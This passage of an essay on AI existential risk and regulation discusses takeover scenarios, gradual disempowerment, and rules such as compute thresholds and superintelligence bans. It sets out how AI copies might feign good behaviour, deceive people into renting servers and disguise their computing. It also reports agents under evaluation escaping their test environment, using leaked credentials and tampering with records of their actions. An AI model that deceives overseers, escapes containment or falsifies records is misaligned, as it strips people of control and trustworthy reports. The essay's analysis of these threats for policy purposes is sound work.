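He assumes that training the first human-level system takes $10^{30}$ calculations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ calculations per second. The computers used for training could then run the system for a total of

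$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. This workforce would be more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

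Later estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put the number at about 7 million in October 2025, counting only tasks that AI could already do, and another method based on the human brain gave about 100,000. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects millions, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he also expects each copy to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as Karnofsky's 300 million at normal speed.

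The result depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. Many current systems reason at length before they answer, which takes more computing. If a copy needed a thousand times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, there would be only 300,000 copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, treats an AI takeover as plausible but not as dependent on such enormous numbers.

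Karnofsky's copies are also more capable than "human-level" suggests. He assumes they can do anything a person can do from a computer, and that they might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and financial traders. Few people could do all of those jobs. His argument therefore applies more to AI that matches skilled professionals than to AI that matches the average adult.

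Karnofsky thinks people might not be able to stop the copies by switching off the computers, because he expects AI to be running large parts of the economy by then, and perhaps robots and weapons too. The copies could behave well while they prepared. They might use payment or deception to get people to rent property for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing normal work. Once they had somewhere safe to run, they could develop weapons and recruit more allies. He doesn't think spreading AI among many companies and governments would help much if the systems were willing to cooperate against people.

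The calculation doesn't show how likely any of this is. Karnofsky assumes from the start that the systems want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, because he wants to show only that they could win. Identical copies might find it easy to work together, but they would also share weaknesses. A trick that beats one copy of KataGo beats every copy, and people could exploit a shared flaw in 300 million copies at once. People would lose this advantage if the copies could learn from the first attack and warn the others.

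In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Krakovna (2015) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on numbers. She considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but would regard general AI as an existential risk even if she knew that one was impossible. She argues that it is hard to put everything people care about into a goal that a machine can follow, and that even a system that understood human values might not adopt them. Almost any goal would also give a system a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. A system connected to the internet might copy itself onto thousands of computers, and researchers might find precautions against this inconvenient and skip them.

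Some of these problems also affect narrow systems. Krakovna describes a program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It built a makeshift radio instead and picked up a signal from nearby computers. The result was harmless because the program could only rearrange a circuit board. A general system that found a similarly unexpected solution could affect much more.

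Krakovna doubts that people would have time to correct such mistakes even without an intelligence explosion, because governments and universities could be too slow to deal with a system that took months or years to reach or pass human level. She also expects researchers and companies to keep making AI more powerful after it reaches human level. That is a good reason to worry about building human-level AI, but it doesn't show that AI would be an existential risk if it stayed at that level. Her arguments about goals and containment support that claim better.

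Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the people most worried about superintelligence, don't think human extinction requires it. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, they call superintelligence "plausibly overkill". The takeover scenario in their book begins with AI only slightly smarter than people. But by "smarter than human" they mean clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. That is well above a typical person's ability, so their remark doesn't imply that human-level AI would be enough.

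### Catastrophe without a single agent

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both imagine AI systems that seek power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses have to employ people and make things they want.

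If AI could do nearly all work better or more cheaply, this dependence would disappear. Companies that insisted on human staff would lose business to companies that didn't. Governments could live on taxes from AI profits and would have less reason to care what their citizens wanted. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder for people to protect themselves by voting or protesting.

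In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but no longer decide what the economy is for, and most economic activity serves AI systems. In the more extreme one, AI uses land and energy so much more profitably than people do that many people can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction without anyone planning it.

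The argument about gradual disempowerment depends much more on breadth than on superhuman ability. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to other jobs. They would have nowhere to move if AI could do almost everything, even if it did each job only as well as a person and somewhat more cheaply. A full set of Drexler's narrow services could replace people just as thoroughly as one general system, so a ban on general systems wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment if companies could cover the same work with thousands of narrow ones.

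An accumulative catastrophe might not require AI that is either general or superhuman. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which misinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission does little harm. Existing narrow systems could contribute to most of the problems she lists.

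It is harder to see why the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and economic crises, usually after much suffering. Kasirzadeh gives a plausible account of how smaller harms could add up and make a disaster more likely, but there is much less support for the last step, that humanity could never recover. Kulveit and colleagues have a better explanation for why it might not. In the past, rulers who neglected people's basic needs eventually ran short of workers and soldiers, but rulers with AI might not need human workers or soldiers.

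Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe changes that reinforce each other but leave out the resistance those changes would provoke. People who lost their jobs or their political influence would presumably organise, strike and vote for restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that AI would weaken the means by which people resist. A strike doesn't achieve much if the employer can do without the strikers. This argument is convincing for a late stage, but much less so for the early years, when companies would still need most of their staff.

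Resistance might not make the world safer. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. A gradual loss of influence might therefore turn into a sudden crisis, with people fighting over systems that are still well below human level in many respects.

People could also deliberately provide whatever a dangerous AI lacks. Carlsmith looks for capability, planning and strategic awareness in an AI system, but a system and its users could have these between them. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI that is very good at hacking and propaganda but has no objectives of its own. The agency's staff can choose the targets, decide when to stop and hide the operation. This wouldn't require AI that plans for itself, so it might be possible sooner.

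Human control limits what such a partnership can do. Staff need time to make decisions, and they may quarrel, leak secrets or refuse an order. They also generally want to survive, which makes them less likely than a badly designed AI to choose a plan that kills everyone. But a small group might use AI to take power from everyone else and keep it. If the group's rule became permanent, most of humanity would still have lost control of its future, though to other people rather than to an AI.

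### Two routes to disaster

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates how narrow and general systems can be dangerous in different ways. Suppose we rate AI systems from 0 to 10 on six abilities: biology, hacking, persuasion, making money, long-term planning and understanding their own situation. A typical person scores 5 on each, and no human scores above 8 on any.

One route to disaster, an engineered pandemic, requires an AI at level 9 in biology and a person willing and able to do everything else. The other, an AI takeover, requires at least level 6 in all six abilities.

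| System | Biology | Each of the other five | Average | Pandemic with human help | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 9 | 1 | 2.3 | Possible | Impossible |
| Broad | 6 | 6 | 6 | Impossible | Possible |
| Uneven | 9 | 6 | 6.5 | Possible | Possible |

The narrow system has by far the lowest average score, but it is the only one of the first two that can help cause the pandemic. The broad system is the one that could take over, though it is only a little better than a typical person at anything. The pandemic risk depends on a system's score in one particular ability, so a chess engine could score 10 at chess without adding to the danger. For a takeover, the lowest score matters most, because one serious weakness gives people a way to stop the system.

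Improving the narrow system from 9 to 10 in biology may make it more useful to a terrorist but brings it no closer to a takeover, whereas improving the broad system by three levels in everything makes both terrorist use and a takeover possible. The uneven system is the closest of the three to the AI of late 2026, though we can't tell from the example whether any real system has reached the required levels.

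The required levels can also change even if the systems don't. If people had already put AI in charge of companies, power grids and weapons, a takeover might require only level 4, because the system would no longer have to win control of them. Several narrow systems might also make up for each other's weaknesses. Six specialists that each scored 9 in a different ability would together meet every requirement for a takeover, if a person or another program could coordinate them.

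## Should safety rules draw the line at abilities, generality or superintelligence?

A law can't simply prohibit dangerous AI, because developers and inspectors need something they can check. In the example with six abilities, every system had scores that made it easy to see which disasters it could cause, but real systems don't come with such scores. The main rules and proposals therefore use something easier to observe, such as a model's results on tests of particular abilities or the amount of computing used to train it. Others rely on a definition of superintelligence, or on whether a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence.

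### Tests of dangerous abilities

The leading AI companies set capability thresholds in their safety policies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or if it could carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

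Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar biology threshold and another for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covers manipulation, meaning a model's ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

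These thresholds don't depend on whether a model is AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise want governments to track expert-level skill in virology, cyberattacks and AI research instead of waiting for AGI. Terrorists could use the first two skills, and skill in AI research could start an intelligence explosion that people fail to control. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, a model may acquire one of these skills long before anyone agrees that it is AGI. To keep dangerous skills from terrorists, they propose that governments track advanced chips, companies protect their models from theft, and AI services screen out dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

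Such thresholds have the great advantage that they can catch a system well below human level overall. But they are only as reliable as the tests, and a test can miss an ability that a cleverer user would find. In practice, developers treat a model as having crossed a threshold once they are no longer confident that it hasn't. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the biology threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. Similarly, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI.

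That is a cautious way to apply a threshold, provided the developer is honest and has staff to do the testing. Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models had reached the thresholds. A company can also rewrite its policy when following it becomes expensive, and competition gives it a reason to.

Company policies also cover only the companies' own models. Anyone can download many of the biological tools that RAND rated red, and OpenAI's framework has no effect on a university laboratory that builds another such tool. A government could apply ability tests to all developers, but it would have to find them first. Someone would also have to list the abilities to test in advance, and Sotala expects that nobody has thought of some of the crucial ones.

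### Counting operations

Computing power is much easier to measure. For most large models, a good approximation of the number of arithmetic operations in training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and $D$ is the number of pieces of data it trains on, such as parts of words. Developers choose both before they start, so they can work out $C$ before the model exists and can do any harm.

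The European Union's AI Act combines this count with a test of generality. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model has "systemic risk" if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this for any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for example because many businesses use it.

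California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, sets its compute threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and covers only models designed for general use. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths is 200,000 times the law's figure of 50 people. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models.

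President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure of $10^{26}$ operations, but added a much lower threshold for biology. Developers had to report to the government if they trained a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, using more than $10^{23}$ operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The lower threshold made a real difference. ESM3, a protein-design model from 2024, has 98 billion parameters and trained on roughly 1.8 trillion pieces of data, so

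$$C \approx 6 \times (98 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{24}$$

ESM3's training compute is ten times the order's biological threshold, but only a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. ESM3 also wouldn't count as a general-purpose model in either place. The order's threshold of $10^{23}$ would still have missed many powerful tools. AlphaFold 2, for example, used about $3 \times 10^{21}$ by an outside estimate, or one thirty-third of that threshold.

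Counting operations is a crude way to identify dangerous models. A very large model could be harmless, and a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today will take $10^{25}$ in about two years. California's law would then no longer cover an equally capable model. Models that reason at length also gain part of their ability from computing they use after training, which these thresholds don't count.

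Compute thresholds work best for deciding which models to examine more closely. The European law comes closest to using them this way, since its threshold creates a presumption that the developer or the Commission can challenge.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

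Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should adopt such a ban immediately rather than wait for another warning shot. ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, justifies the ban by the risk of human extinction. *A Narrow Path*, a more detailed plan that Miotti helped write in 2024, would also ban some of the steps towards superintelligence, including AI that can break out of its computing environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. This gives inspectors something to look for before a superintelligence exists.

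Legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan, 2026).

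The October 2025 definition has a serious loophole. A system could beat everyone at mathematics, hacking and biology but fall outside the definition because it was bad at learning from experience. Its developer might leave a few weaknesses in place to keep it outside. It is also unclear whether "all humans" means every individual or all of humanity working together. A rule based on Genewein and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to beat large groups of experts, would permit even more systems.

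The word "intelligence" is part of the problem. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, uses the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for it, a "suitcase word", because it covers many separate processes, such as reasoning, perception and planning. Sinha thinks that terms like "superintelligence" mislead people about what AI does and derail laws. But Sinha also points out that countries have written privacy laws even though privacy has no single definition. They did it by listing particular harms and protections, which is closer to the approach in *A Narrow Path* than to a one-sentence ban.

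### Aguirre's caps and tiers

Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes stricter and more precise proposals in *Keep the Future Human* than the institute does in its statement. He would cap the computing used to train any one model at $10^{27}$ operations, and the computing used to run it at $10^{20}$ operations per second. The first cap limits how capable a system can become, and the second limits how fast it can work. Since only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, he thinks governments could enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips.

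If copies that work together count as one system, the second cap also limits their number. Karnofsky assumed that one human-level copy needs $10^{14}$ operations per second. At that rate the cap allows

$$\frac{10^{20}}{10^{14}} = 10^{6}$$

or a million copies, where Karnofsky imagined 300 million. A million tireless professionals would still be a very large workforce. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing, the cap would allow only a thousand of them.

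The largest companies may already have exceeded the training cap. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, according to an outside estimate. Genewein and colleagues' figures for cheaper hardware and higher spending imply that available computing grows about 3.75-fold a year, so a similar project a year later would use about $1.9 \times 10^{27}$. Aguirre proposed the cap in March 2025 as a limit on future systems, but it would now probably require companies to retire existing ones or obtain an exemption.

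Below the caps, Aguirre would regulate systems by how many of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they have to a high degree. Systems strong in only one would face few requirements. Systems strong in two would need registration and a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low. Systems strong in all three would need approval before training and a guarantee from the developer that people could control them. Nobody can give such a guarantee at present, so this tier would work much like a ban. Developers of these systems would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had been careful. Aguirre would exempt weaker and more controllable systems from it to give companies a financial reason to build those instead.

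These tiers, like Aguirre's account of the danger, suit loss of control better than misuse. They also require someone to decide what counts as high generality and high autonomy. Generality comes in degrees, and a customer may be able to add autonomy after the developer has registered the model as a tool. A regulator would therefore have to classify a model by what people could easily turn it into.

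### Could a ban hold while human-level AI stayed legal?

Aguirre would stop both human-level general systems and superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone is more attractive politically, because companies could keep nearly everything they already sell. But they could also use large numbers of human-level systems for AI research, and those systems could help build the prohibited superintelligence.

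Suppose training a human-level system takes $10^{27}$ operations and training a superintelligence takes a hundred times as many. A cap of $10^{27}$ operations would at first allow the human-level system and block the superintelligence. If better algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year, a superintelligence could be trained under the cap after a little over four years, since $3^{4.2} \approx 100$. If human-level AI sped this up to a factor of ten each year, it would take two years.

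Governments could lower the cap as fast as algorithms improved. Human-level systems would stay legal, because they would need less computing too. At threefold a year, though, the cap after ten years would be

$$\frac{10^{27}}{3^{10}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. A single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, could do that much work in about two months. Inspectors who had started by watching large data centres would have to find individual machines. The numbers for human-level AI and superintelligence are invented, but any cap on computing has this problem as long as algorithms keep improving.

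The law could also bar companies from using AI to improve AI without close human supervision. Algorithms should then improve more slowly, and the cap should last longer. But automating research is one of the main reasons companies want human-level AI, and an AI that debugs a training program does much the same work as one that debugs a website. Inspectors would need access to a company's internal records, which is much more access than they would need to count chips.

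Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, thinks the ban on superintelligence proposed in the October 2025 statement can't be turned into workable policy. He asks how scientists could agree that a superintelligence is safe if nobody is allowed to build one. He also worries that whoever had the authority to lift the ban would hold a dangerous monopoly. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replies that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It could treat AI companies like drug companies and make them show that a product meets safety standards before they sell it. A company that couldn't show how it would control a superintelligence wouldn't get permission.

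Tegmark's reply handles the problem of definition well because it puts the burden of proof on the company. The comparison with drugs works less well for timing. An untested drug does little harm in storage, but an AI might escape during training or start speeding up research inside the company. Approval would therefore have to come before internal use, and perhaps before training, when there is less evidence to judge.

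Other countries might also refuse to take part. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect voluntary pauses to hold when states are competing, and describe a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear strategy. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by destroying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To make it more stable, they suggest that states declare in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the data centres.

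Deterrence might enforce a ban on superintelligence without a treaty, but it works badly if the ban permits human-level AI. Both kinds of project use the same chips in the same kind of building, and the main difference could be the instructions researchers give their existing systems. A rival might therefore bomb a legal data centre by mistake, or wait for certainty and act too late.

A ban on superintelligence could hold for some years if governments combined it with a falling cap on computing and strict limits on automated AI research. Without those measures, it seems unlikely to hold for long. No major government has yet adopted this combination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that world leaders made at the United Nations in September, but asked for practical solutions.

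### Three systems under the four kinds of rule

Suppose a start-up trains a protein-design model like ESM3, using $10^{24}$ operations. The model designs proteins better than any person and does nothing else.

An arms manufacturer has built a drone controller like Swift, the champion racer. Swift's network trained for about 50 minutes on a computer with one graphics card. Even at the card's full speed of $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, the training would have used only about $10^{17}$ operations, a hundred-millionth of the European threshold.

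The third system is a general agent that a large AI company trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. It does most computer work as well as a skilled professional and finds security holes better than anyone, but it learns poorly from experience.

| Rule | Protein-design model | Drone controller | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company ability thresholds | Missed, because the start-up has no such policy | Missed | Caught, if tests reveal its hacking skill |
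| EU test for systemic risk | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| California's SB 53 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Ban on superintelligence | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Aguirre's tiers | Few requirements (strong in one property) | Registration and a safety case (strong in two) | Approval before training (strong in all three) |

The superintelligence ban is the only rule that covers none of the three systems. Its supporters might answer that it isn't meant to, and that other laws should deal with weapons and biology. That is fair, but it means a safety policy needs more than the ban.

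Aguirre's tiers put the drone above the protein model because the drone is autonomous as well as highly skilled. But the number of properties a system has doesn't measure how much harm it could do. For catastrophic risk, the order is probably backwards, because a virus, unlike a drone, can spread by itself.

None of the other rules covers the drone. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't help, because a limit below $10^{17}$ operations would cover a huge range of ordinary software. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for risky uses, such as AI in critical infrastructure, but it exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes. To cover this drone, a rule would have to be about weapons.

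Suppose a customer connects the general agent to the protein model. The agent chooses a target, runs the model, interprets the results and plans the laboratory work. Most of the rules in the table would apply to each system separately, and the agent might pass its biology test because testers hadn't given it the protein model. The companies' thresholds could catch the combination, but only if testers gave the agent the tools a capable criminal would use.

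### The case against capability thresholds

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think abilities, generality and superintelligence are all the wrong places to draw the line. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world as people gradually found uses for them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. A company might build a very capable AI in a year, but hospitals, courts and power companies would still have to decide how far to rely on it.

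A follow-up essay argues that AGI isn't a milestone, because no threshold of capability leads to sudden effects. Nobody could observe the arrival of AGI the way they can observe a nuclear test, which shows everyone that a bomb works. This is particularly true if AGI is defined by the economically valuable work it can do, because people would learn what work that was only by using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful request. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, depending on who sends it and why. An email provider can see suspicious links and thousands of identical messages, so it can stop the fraud more easily than the AI company can. They therefore prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences throughout society. They think that trying to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power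 and would fail completely if one dangerous model leaked.

Their argument is right about the drone and the selling program in the flash crash. Measuring how intelligent either one was would not have shown how dangerous it was. The drone's danger depends on the explosive and the person who orders the attack, and the selling program's danger depended on the state of the market.

The argument works less well for harms that don't require wide adoption, such as a terrorist attack with a virus. AI can also do harm before its developer releases it. Sinha describes an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got past the barriers around their test environment, used leaked credentials to enter the servers of the AI company Hugging Face and tampered with records of what they had done. Sinha objects to how dramatically people reported this, and better protection of the credentials might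 have prevented it. But nobody had yet adopted the agents as a product, so a rule that applied only when a company released a system would have taken effect too late.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores reveal much about AI's practical effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge. The practical skills lawyers need are much harder to measure.

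This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of what AI will do to the economy. It is a weaker reason to stop testing for dangerous abilities, because resilience depends on such tests too. Defenders need to know which abilities are coming so that a city, for example, can prepare for a new kind of cyberattack.

### The American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress that would regulate the most advanced models partly by what their developers do with them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

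Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. The bill would presumably let a company use an unapproved model internally for as long as it liked.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters in both parties, would apply earlier. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models gained abilities, or how much went into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The act comes closer than any other bill to regulating the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, and it does not need to define either. Most of its provisions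 would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. Its revised version relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, from July 2026, based a developer's duties on its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Company size is easy to check, and using it spares small firms paperwork, but a small firm can build a dangerous biological tool. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers to be even weaker.

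All three bills target advanced general models, so they probably wouldn't cover the protein-design model or the drone controller. SAFE would require a government test of the general agent before its own developer could use it, and MONITOR would require a check before release.

### When the government calls everything "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order defines SI as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition therefore includes spam filters and the chess program Stockfish. Neither is close to being superintelligent in the older sense, which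 Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* explains.

The order has changed very little in law. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording and cover the same technologies as before. The firm warns of trouble if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

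Congress could make a bigger change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI and consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. If the new definition is as broad as the one in the order, American law will have no separate term for the superintelligence that campaigners want to prohibit. Congressman Ted Lieu has said he expects Congress to reserve "SI" for advanced language models that are near or have reached real superintelligence, which would preserve the distinction.

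In the first week of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the executive branch's definition of the term, that ban would cover spam filters. Until Congress decides on a definition, anyone who writes a ban will have to specify what it covers instead of relying on the word "superintelligence".
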